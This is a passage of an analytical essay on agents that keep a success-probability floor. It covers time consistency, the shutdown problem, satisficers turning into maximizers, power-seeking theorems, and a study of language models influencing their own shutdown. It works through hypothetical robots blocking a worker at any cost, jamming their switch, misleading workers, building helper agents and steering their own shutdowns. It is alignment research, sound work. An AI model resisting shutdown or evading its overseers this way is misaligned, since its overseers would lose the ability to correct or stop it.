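Carpentier, Chancelier and colleagues (2010), in *Dynamic consistency for Stochastic Optimal Control problems*, treat the same difficulty as a question of what the agent has to remember. They show that a probability constraint on the final state breaks time consistency if each later problem keeps the constraint's original level, which they call a naive modelling choice. Consistency returns if the agent bases its decisions on the whole probability distribution of the states it might have been in, but that is usually too much to compute.

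Carpentier, Chancelier and De Lara (2022), in *Time Consistency for Multistage Stochastic Optimization Problems under Constraints in Expectation*, found a much smaller record that also works. The agent keeps the current level of the constraint as part of its state. It may raise the level after some events and lower it after others, as long as the changes average to zero. In one of their examples, a reservoir manager sells electricity over twelve periods and must have a 0.9 probability of ending with at least the starting amount of water. If the manager accepts a lower probability after a dry period, they must require a correspondingly higher one after a wet period.

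The robot can divide its floor of 0.90 between the two worlds in many ways.

| Floor if easy | Floor if hard | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 10.5 |
| 0.95 | 0.85 | 5.2 |
| 0.99 | 0.81 | 1 |

A reapplied floor allows only the first row. A whole-plan floor lets the robot pick the cheapest.

The 2022 paper also shows that a plan computed from a price fixed at the start isn't time consistent. This is compatible with the argument for priced agents because Carpentier and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which the plan must be optimal for every starting state and every level of the constraint. They also ask whether the original price would still enforce the original level later, and usually it wouldn't. For example, a price of 100 goes with a floor of 0.90 at the start, but it doesn't make the robot meet that floor in the hard world, even though the plan is still the best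 one at that price.

Other constraints require the agent to remember other things. *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates* (2026) limits the probability that the total cost exceeds a budget. To plan step by step under that limit, the agent also has to keep track of the cost so far.

### Objections to a whole-plan floor

A whole-plan floor can permit behaviour that looks reckless if you see only one branch of the plan. Chong and colleagues give the example of a person who wants to limit the risk of going broke before retirement and has a very small chance of winning the lottery. If a win is unlikely enough, the best plan after winning is to squander everything, because going broke in such a rare case hardly changes the overall risk.

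Ho, Becker and colleagues (2023) make a similar complaint in *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, using the example of a rover exploring a cave. Tunnel A offers a higher reward than tunnel B but may be rocky, and rocks do 10 units of damage to the wheels. The rover has to keep its expected damage to 5 or less. It starts out giving tunnel A a 50 percent chance of being rocky, then gets a reading that is right 80 percent of the time. If the reading indicates rocks, the expected damage in tunnel A is 8. Under the best whole-plan policy, the rover enters anyway, because the expected damage after the opposite reading is only 2 and the two cases average 5. Ho and colleagues call this stochastic self-destruction.

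Whether this is a fault depends on why the limit is there. The policy is sensible if the operator has a hundred rovers and cares about the total damage. But an operator who has one rover and can already see that the tunnel is probably rocky gains nothing from the damage that rover would have avoided after a different reading.

Replanning alone doesn't solve the problem. If a rover sets out under the whole-plan policy and then reapplies the limit after a bad reading, it turns away from tunnel A. In a simplified version of the problem, Ho and colleagues find that this rover earns less on average than one that chose tunnel B at the start.

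Osogami and Morimura (2012), in *Time-Consistency of Optimization Problems*, give an example where the loss is certain. A traveller wants the shortest expected journey, subject to a limit of 130 on a measure of risk that gives extra weight to long delays. The best plan is to drive to a junction and look at the traffic, then detour through a town called B if it is normal and drive straight on if it is busy. But once the traveller sees that the traffic is busy, driving straight on has a risk of about 144, so reapplying the limit forces the detour in that case too. The traveller therefore always ends up going through B, which takes 15 minutes to reach via the junction and only 10 directly, and so is sure to lose five minutes.

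Osogami and Morimura prove that such problems are time consistent if the objective is suitable, such as an expected value, and if any policy that satisfies the constraint today is sure to satisfy it tomorrow. A success floor of exactly 1 meets the second condition, since a plan that is certain to succeed remains so whatever the agent learns. With any lower floor, bad news may reduce the agent's chance of success below the floor.

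Ho and colleagues instead have the rover plan for the later limits from the start. At every point it might reach, the expected damage up to then plus the expected damage from then on must be within the limit. They prove that Bellman's principle holds again and that, if any policy meets all the limits, there is a best policy that uses no randomness. In their tests, the rewards were competitive with those of the usual whole-plan policies.

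A designer could do the same with a success floor, though not at every point, because a robot that has just learned it failed has no chance of success left. Unlike the traveller, a robot that planned for its later floors would foresee its own later choices. But this time consistency wouldn't make it welcome information. In the easy-or-hard example, it would foresee that looking raises its expected cost to 10.5, and it would still accept up to 9.5 in extra cost to avoid looking.

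Time consistency also does not make the agent one that maximizes success at a price. *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* starts from a policy that no other policy uniformly beats, and constructs measures of risk under which that policy is time consistent. Very many policies are therefore time consistent if the objective can be chosen afterwards.

### Which version behaves like a priced agent

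Only the whole-plan floor behaves like a price over time. The agent can calculate its price at the start and use it in every situation it planned for, breaking any ties with the remaining floor. The agent never incurs a cost to avoid free information, and it has no reason to depart from its plan.

How far this goes depends on how much the plan covers. In the inspection example, seeing on arrival whether a warehouse is tidy or cluttered can also count as learning something. Suppose the robot is equally likely to be sent to either kind, and a single success floor of 0.95 covers both.

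| Floor of 0.95 | Cost and success, tidy | Cost and success, cluttered | Average cost | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separately in each warehouse | 4, 0.95 | 20, 0.95 | 12 | 80 and 400 |
| Once for both | 6.5, 0.969 | 14.5, 0.931 | 10.5 | 209 in both |

When one success floor covers both warehouses together, the robot inspects its route more in the tidy warehouse, where extra reliability adds less cost, and less in the cluttered one. A priced agent with λ = 209 does the same. The price differed between the warehouses because the robot reapplied the floor in each.

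To set a single price, however, the robot must first know what kinds of warehouse it may meet and how often. If it comes to a flooded warehouse, which its model had treated as impossible, the formula for the remaining floor divides by a probability of zero and gives no answer. A priced agent keeps using λ, and so can a floor-keeping agent that recorded its price. An agent that remembers only its floor of 0.95 has to treat the flooded warehouse as a new problem and apply that floor again.

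## Whether the agent resists interference and builds stronger agents

A plan can also fail because someone switches the robot off. Much of the worry about maximizers comes from such cases. An agent that gains from any increase in its probability of success has a reason to prevent its own shutdown, gather more resources than its task needs, and build other agents that make success more certain. A floor-keeping agent gains nothing from success above its floor, so it might seem to have no reason to do these things.

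### Small chances of shutdown

Take the robot that pays in advance for parcels that each arrive half the time. It needs 6.6 of them, at a cost of 1 each, to meet a floor of 0.99. Now suppose that, with probability s, a worker switches the robot off before any parcel arrives. This stops them all, as the locked dock did, so the number of parcels needed to meet a floor of p is

n = log₂((1 − s)/(1 − s − p)).

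The robot could instead buy protection, such as a locked cover for its switch. It will pay up to the cost of the extra parcels it would otherwise need. A small chance s of shutdown lowers the success probability by about ps, which costs λps to replace at the shadow price. A priced agent with the same λ also values the lost success at λps, so it would pay the same amount.

| Chance of shutdown | Parcels needed for a floor of 0.99 | Most the floor-keeping agent would pay to remove the risk | Most a priced agent at λ = 144 would pay |
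|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 6.8 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| 0.5% | 7.6 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 0.9% | 10.0 | 3.3 | 1.3 |
| 0.99% | 13.3 | 6.6 | 1.4 |
| 1% | No number is enough | Any amount | 1.4 |

At a shutdown chance of 0.1 percent, the two agents are almost indistinguishable.

A floor does remove the incentive when it isn't binding. In the earlier example where the basic plan is the cheapest option and the floor is only 0.70, the robot succeeds 80 percent of the time. It would still meet its floor with a shutdown chance of up to 12.5 percent, so it would pay nothing to remove that risk. A priced agent with λ at 100 would pay nearly 12 to remove a risk of that size. People hope a floor will provide this mildness, but it does so only when the cheapest way of doing the job is more reliable than the floor requires. A cost-minimizing robot will give up spare reliability whenever doing so saves anything.

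### Chances of shutdown that the floor can't absorb

At a shutdown chance of 1 percent, the robot can't reach 0.99 however many parcels it sends. Only plans that make shutdown less likely can meet the floor, so the robot takes the cheapest one that does, whether it costs 10 or a million. The priced agent would still spend only about 1.4 to remove the risk. If protection costs more than that, it sends 6.6 parcels and accepts a success probability of 0.98.

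In general, if the agent can't be certain of success even without interference, a shutdown chance of 1 − p or more rules out every plan that doesn't reduce that chance. A smaller chance is enough if the agent's best plan falls some way short of certain success. In the four-plan example, the exhaustive plan succeeds 99 percent of the time without interference, so a plan that doesn't reduce the chance of shutdown can't meet a floor of 0.95 once that chance exceeds 1 − 0.95/0.99, or about 4 percent.

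A designer who asks for more reliability therefore also gets more resistance to shutdown. The parcel robot can tolerate a shutdown chance of almost 10 percent with a floor of 0.9, but less than 0.1 percent with a floor of 0.999. A higher price has a similar but limited effect on a priced agent. At λ = 1,443, which matches a floor of 0.999, the agent would accept about 14 in added cost to remove a 1 percent risk.

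The floor-keeping robot stops protecting itself at some point. Suppose a cover costs 20 and reduces the chance of shutdown from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. The robot buys it because it can't meet the floor without it. A second cover that reduced the chance to 0.25 percent would save the robot only 0.6 parcels, so it would buy that cover only if it cost 0.6 or less. An agent that counted only success would buy both, and a third if one were available.

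If the robot has no way of preventing shutdown, its behaviour depends on the fallback its designer chose for floors that it can't meet.

### When the worker arrives

The robot may learn about a shutdown only when a worker walks toward its switch. Its response depends on whether it has a whole-plan floor or a reapplied one.

Suppose a worker comes to switch the robot off in one run out of 200, and the robot can block the worker at a cost of 300. With a whole-plan floor of 0.99, the robot sends 7.6 parcels and lets the worker switch it off. Blocking every time would add 1.5 to its expected cost and save only one parcel, and blocking some of the time is no better. The robot's successes in the other 199 runs already meet the floor, so the remaining floor is zero when the worker appears.

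Once the worker is coming, the robot can succeed only by blocking the worker, so a robot with a reapplied floor blocks at any cost. A designer could easily build this version by accident, by rerunning the planner after every new observation with the same instruction to be 99 percent sure of success. A priced agent at λ = 144 lets the worker through, since a success is worth only 144 to it and blocking costs 300.

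The whole-plan floor gives this protection only while shutdowns are rare. If workers came in 2 percent of runs, the robot would have to block them in more than half of those runs.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects to arguments of this general kind on the grounds that a request to shut down is evidence that something terrible may happen if the agent continues. An agent that cares about such outcomes may then want to be off. But the parcel robot's objective contains only deliveries and cost, so it uses the request only to update its estimate of how likely shutdown is, unless the designer includes the harm in C(π) or in the definition of success.

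### An opponent that makes the goal harder

The properties listed in Armstrong's *Defining a limited satisficer* include two about other agents. A limited satisficer for some goal shouldn't effectively help an agent that maximizes the same goal, and it shouldn't effectively resist one that minimizes it.

A commenter doubted that a threshold could provide the second property. They argued that a satisficer wouldn't do much while it met its threshold, but "would use everything it has" to stop a minimizer that made the threshold difficult to meet. The shutdown calculation supports the commenter, because the robot will accept any cost to stop even a worker with only a 1 percent chance of reaching the switch.

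Armstrong replied that this was exactly the behaviour to avoid, and that the post used "satisficer" in an informal sense, without a fixed threshold. When people design satisficers, they set the threshold according to how hard the problem is and what they can achieve. Armstrong wanted to automate that step too.

If the threshold falls as the cost of success rises, the agent behaves much more like a priced agent. When it faces the 1 percent risk, the priced agent lets its success probability fall from 0.99 to 0.98 rather than act to prevent the drop. Armstrong's reply therefore avoids the problem, but the designer can no longer state a level of reliability in advance, which is what made a floor attractive.

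Armstrong also suggested testing such agents by giving them hypothetical destructive powers that cost nothing to use and seeing whether they use them. A floor-keeping agent could fail this test even when nobody opposes it. If using a power would save it half a parcel and its cost measure leaves out the damage, it has a reason to use that power.

### Becoming or building a maximizer

Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argued that a satisficer can easily reach its threshold by turning itself into a maximizer. The expected utility of a world with an agent that maximizes U is at least as high as with an otherwise identical satisficer, because a satisficer sometimes makes a worse choice. If a satisficer has a complicated strategy that meets its threshold, it can also meet the threshold by becoming a maximizer and carrying out the strategy that way. This may be simpler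 for an agent that can rewrite itself.

Several commenters asked why a satisficer that already met its threshold would bother to become a maximizer. One answered with an example in which Sally, a satisficer on a game show, wants an expected nine paperclips. She gets eight if she loses a coin toss. If she wins, she can take nine or turn them down and receive ten. She knows that as a satisficer she would accept the nine, so she expects only ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5. A maximizer would hold out for ten and expect ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9, so Sally can meet her threshold only by rewriting herself as a maximizer before the toss.

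Sally runs into trouble because she reapplies her threshold after the toss. If she applied it to her whole plan instead, she could plan from the start to refuse the nine and wouldn't need to become anything else. Another commenter made a similar point about satisficers that choose a whole strategy in advance, and added that such an agent could still use its original tie-breaking rule among strategies that meet the threshold. The floor-keeping agent's tie-breaking rule is to take the lowest-cost strategy.

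This rule may not help, because Armstrong's argument already assumes that the satisficer prefers the easier way, and building a maximizer may be easy. Arbital calls satisficing reflectively consistent, because a satisficer is content to build another satisficer, but not reflectively stable, because it may be equally content to build a maximizer. Yudkowsky compares the satisficer to a very intelligent person who gets lazy and, with limited effort, builds an AI to do the work. *Can we just make it lazy?*, part of the online material for Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the same argument about an agent that dislikes effort.

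Whether minimizing cost prevents this depends on whether the robot counts its helper's costs as well as its own. Suppose the robot can carry out the careful plan itself for 4, or spend 2 on building a helper. The helper could be a maximizer that spends 1,000 to make delivery almost certain, or an agent with its own floor of 0.95 that carries out the careful plan.

| Plan | Cost to the robot alone | Cost including the helper |
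|---|---|---|
| Do the job itself | 4 | 4 |
| Build a maximizer | 2 | 1,002 |
| Build a floor-keeping helper | 2 | 6 |

If C(π) covers only the robot's own battery, the robot builds a helper and has no reason to prefer a mild one. The robot does the job itself if C(π) also covers everything the helper uses.

Counting every cost is difficult. In the step-by-step model used earlier, the run and the counting both end when the robot reaches the goal, so a maximizer that keeps collecting resources after the delivery, in case the delivery went wrong, adds nothing to C(π). One of Armstrong's commenters described this danger of a helper carrying on unsupervised after the satisficer is satisfied. To include those resources, the designer would have to extend the count well past the delivery, and the robot would have to predict what an agent more capable than itself would spend.

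It is also unclear what counts as a helper. Arbital points out that even a thermostat puts some optimization pressure on its surroundings, so an agent may add such pressure in many ways without building another agent. Yudkowsky would count the optimization done by anything the agent creates against the agent, and might allow it to build a second agent as mild as itself. This rule would exclude the thousand-unit maximizer even if its spending were hard to predict, but applying the rule requires measuring optimization, which nobody can yet do.

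Even when every cost is counted, a robot that can't meet its floor alone may build another. Suppose again that the robot has a 1 percent chance of shutdown and a floor of 0.99. It could build a second robot with its own switch, which workers press independently of the first. If each robot sends about 3.5 parcels, each succeeds 90 percent of the time, and at least one succeeds 99 percent of the time. Together they send 6.9 parcels, only slightly more than one robot would need if it were never shut down. If there is no cheaper way to meet the floor, the robot will build the second one whatever it costs. A priced agent at λ = 144 would build it only if it cost less than about 1.2.

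Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that training could produce a reliably lazy agent. *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness* predicts that practice problems that penalize excessive effort would produce a superficial fix, which would fail as the AI became capable enough to cure cancer. They argue that a planner that pushes the world in one direction has a simpler structure than one that pushes only a little and never builds anything that pushes harder. They base this on their reading of past research on the problem and offer no experiment. The argument is about whether training can give an agent the intended objective, so it would apply even to a perfectly designed cost measure.

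### Whether satisficers tend to seek power

Alexander Turner and colleagues first proved a more general claim for optimal agents, that most goals favour staying switched on and keeping options open. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) extended it to many other ways of choosing, including satisficing, in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*.

In their simplest example, either a ghost kills the video-game character Pac-Man at once, or he survives and reaches a cherry or an apple. The utilities 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these three outcomes in six ways. Death has the highest utility in two of them and a fruit does in the other four, so a maximizer survives in most cases.

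Their satisficer chooses with equal probability among all outcomes above a threshold. With a threshold of 3, death is unacceptable in two of the six orders, so the satisficer always survives. In the other four, death and one fruit are both acceptable, so it survives half the time. Death is never more likely than survival. Under the general theorem, if the outcomes that require power contain n copies of those that don't, at least n times as many arrangements of the utilities favour the outcomes that require power as favour the others. The theorem applies to any decision rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the available options.

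A floor-keeping agent instead chooses the cheapest outcome that counts as success. Suppose that dying costs nothing, reaching a fruit costs 1, and any outcome worth at least 3 counts as success. Death then counts as success in four of the six orders, so the agent chooses it in those four and survives in only two. If the designer raises the threshold to 8, so that only the best outcome counts, the agent survives in four. Cost minimization can therefore reverse the tendency to survive when the goal is easy to satisfy, but a demanding goal restores it. If surviving cost less than dying, the agent would favour survival even with an easy goal.

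Turner and Tadepalli say their results don't prove that anyone will build misaligned agents that seek power over the world. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, goes further and argues that such results are little help in predicting what any given agent will do, because an agent acts on the utilities it has, and rearranging them describes other possible agents. Thorstad also replaces the single shutdown state in Turner's original model with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland has enough states, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. Either designers have an easy way to keep agents harmless, or sensible agents would treat Dreamland much like shutdown, in which case counting states was a poor guide to what they would do about shutdown.

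The parcel calculation concerns one agent with a stated goal and doesn't depend on counting goals. It needs only the assumptions that shutdown counts as failure and that the agent can influence whether it is shut down. A designer can change whether shutdown counts as failure.

### Leaving shutdown out of the floor

One remedy is to apply the floor only to runs in which nobody switches the robot off. It then has to satisfy

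P(success | no shutdown) ≥ p.

In the parcel example, the chance of shutdown cancels out of the calculation, so the robot sends 6.6 parcels whether that chance is 0.1 percent or 50 percent. It therefore has no reason to buy a cover for its off switch.

But the robot may now have a reason to get itself switched off. If being shut down before it sends any parcels saves their cost, a robot that can raise its chance of shutdown to 90 percent can cut its expected cost from 6.6 to about 0.7. The designer can prevent this by averaging cost over the same runs as success.

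The robot could also raise its measured success rate by choosing which runs to leave out. In the easy-or-hard example, neither plan meets a floor of 0.95. But if the robot takes the light plan and gets a worker to switch it off in 71 percent of hard cases, where it fails most often, it succeeds in 95 percent of the remaining runs.

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) makes the most developed proposal of this kind, although it uses expected utility instead of a floor. The agent has preferences only between courses of events that last equally long before shutdown. Together with other conditions, this implies that it maximizes expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is, so it gains nothing by making shutdown earlier or later. A version with a floor would require a given success rate at each length, but that wouldn't obviously stop the robot from steering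 shutdowns toward the hard cases.

This remedy also makes the agent ignore good reasons to keep running. It wouldn't repair a frayed power cable just to avoid an accidental shutdown. Thorstad describes a simple game in which an agent collects coins for two steps, or for five if it first presses a button. An agent that is neutral about length plays the short game half the time, however many coins it could collect in the long one, so there is no upper limit on how many coins it could miss out on.

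*Towards shutdownable agents generalizing stochastic choice* (Cullen et al., 2026) tests whether language models trained for this neutrality would accept a lower score to influence when they are shut down. In one prompt, the model has to summarize a legal case for a score out of 10. It has a 65 percent chance of an early shutdown, which limits it to a score of 3, and a 35 percent chance of a late one, which allows a 9. It can write a script that raises the chance of a late shutdown to 75 percent, but writing it takes time and lowers the score by 2 in either case. The script raises the expected score from 5.1 to 5.5, so a model that maximizes its expected score writes it. A neutral model doesn't, because the script lowers its score whether shutdown is early or late.

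A floor-keeping agent's behavior would depend on how success is defined. If success means a score of at least 7 and the floor is 0.7, the agent writes the script, which raises its success probability from 0.35 to 0.75. If a score of 3 is enough, the agent is already certain to succeed and does not change the shutdown time.

Cullen and colleagues trained four models on choices that involved no chance, rewarding them for good work at each length and for varying the length they chose. These models gave up points to influence shutdown less often than the same models trained only for score. The share of answers that did so was lower by 5 to 20 percentage points in one test and by 17 to 27 percentage points in a second, where the model had little to gain. Training included no choices with uncertain shutdown times, so the neutrality carried over to a new kind of problem. However, the points were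 part of a hypothetical exercise, and the experiment didn't include a success floor.

### Counting shutdown as success

A simpler change is to treat shutdown as a success. The parcel robot then has no reason to prevent it, since a run that ends in shutdown counts toward the success floor.

Shutdown may also be the lowest-cost way to meet the floor. If pressing its own switch costs 0.1, the robot will press it instead of sending 6.6 parcels. Thorstad restates a theorem of Thornley's that leads to a similar conclusion. Under certain assumptions, an agent that prefers what follows shutdown to what follows staying on will reliably cause its own shutdown, and an agent with the opposite preference will reliably prevent it. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) therefore requires that an agent neither block its shutdown nor force it, and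 its model gives the agent an explicit option for each.

A designer could count a shutdown as success only if the robot didn't cause it. This needs a test of causation that the robot can't get around. For example, a robot forbidden to press its own off switch could drive erratically until a worker pressed it.

Even if the robot never influences its switch, the designer can no longer infer from the floor how reliable the deliveries are. If workers switch the robot off in half of all runs, it meets a floor of 0.99 by succeeding in only 98 percent of the rest. If they switch it off in 99 percent of runs, it meets the floor without sending anything.

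### Limiting the price or the budget

The designer could instead leave shutdown as a failure and limit what the robot will do to avoid it by capping the price at 500. The robot would then pay up to 3.2 to remove a 1 percent chance of shutdown. The priced agent at λ = 144 would pay up to 1.4, and an agent with an uncapped floor would pay any amount. If the capped robot can't remove the risk for 3.2 or less, it sends 8.4 parcels and succeeds 98.7 percent of the time.

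With the cap, the robot is no longer guaranteed to meet its success floor exactly when reliability has become too costly. It also still has some incentive to resist shutdown, which grows with the threat. The capped robot would accept a cost of about 247 to remove a 50 percent chance of shutdown. A lower cap would reduce that amount, but a cap below 144 would make the robot miss its floor even without a threat of shutdown.

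A limit on total cost is stricter. If a budget of 12 takes priority over the floor, a robot facing a 1 percent chance of shutdown can't spend a million on protection. After paying for 6.6 parcels, it has 5.4 left. If removing the risk costs more than that, the robot can't reach the 0.99 floor and switches to its fallback.

The cost limit has to apply to every run, not just to the average. If workers come in one run out of a hundred, a robot that blocks them only then could incur a cost of up to 536 each time and still keep its average at 12. No limit prevents low-cost resistance. If the robot can jam its switch at a cost of 2, or mislead a worker at no cost, it does so and meets the success floor well within the limit. The designer also gives up any task that costs more than expected, even when the extra cost has nothing to do with shutdown.

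*Jan Kulveit's corrigibility thoughts distilked* describes a softer budget for computation. The AI system receives a penalty for every bit that flips inside it, and the penalty starts very small but rises quickly as the system does more processing. Kulveit intends this to keep a limited system limited and suggests that it works best alongside other safeguards. It would discourage a floor-keeping agent from searching through a million plans for a slightly lower cost. But because the penalty covers only computation inside the system, the agent could avoid it by building a helper that runs on another computer.
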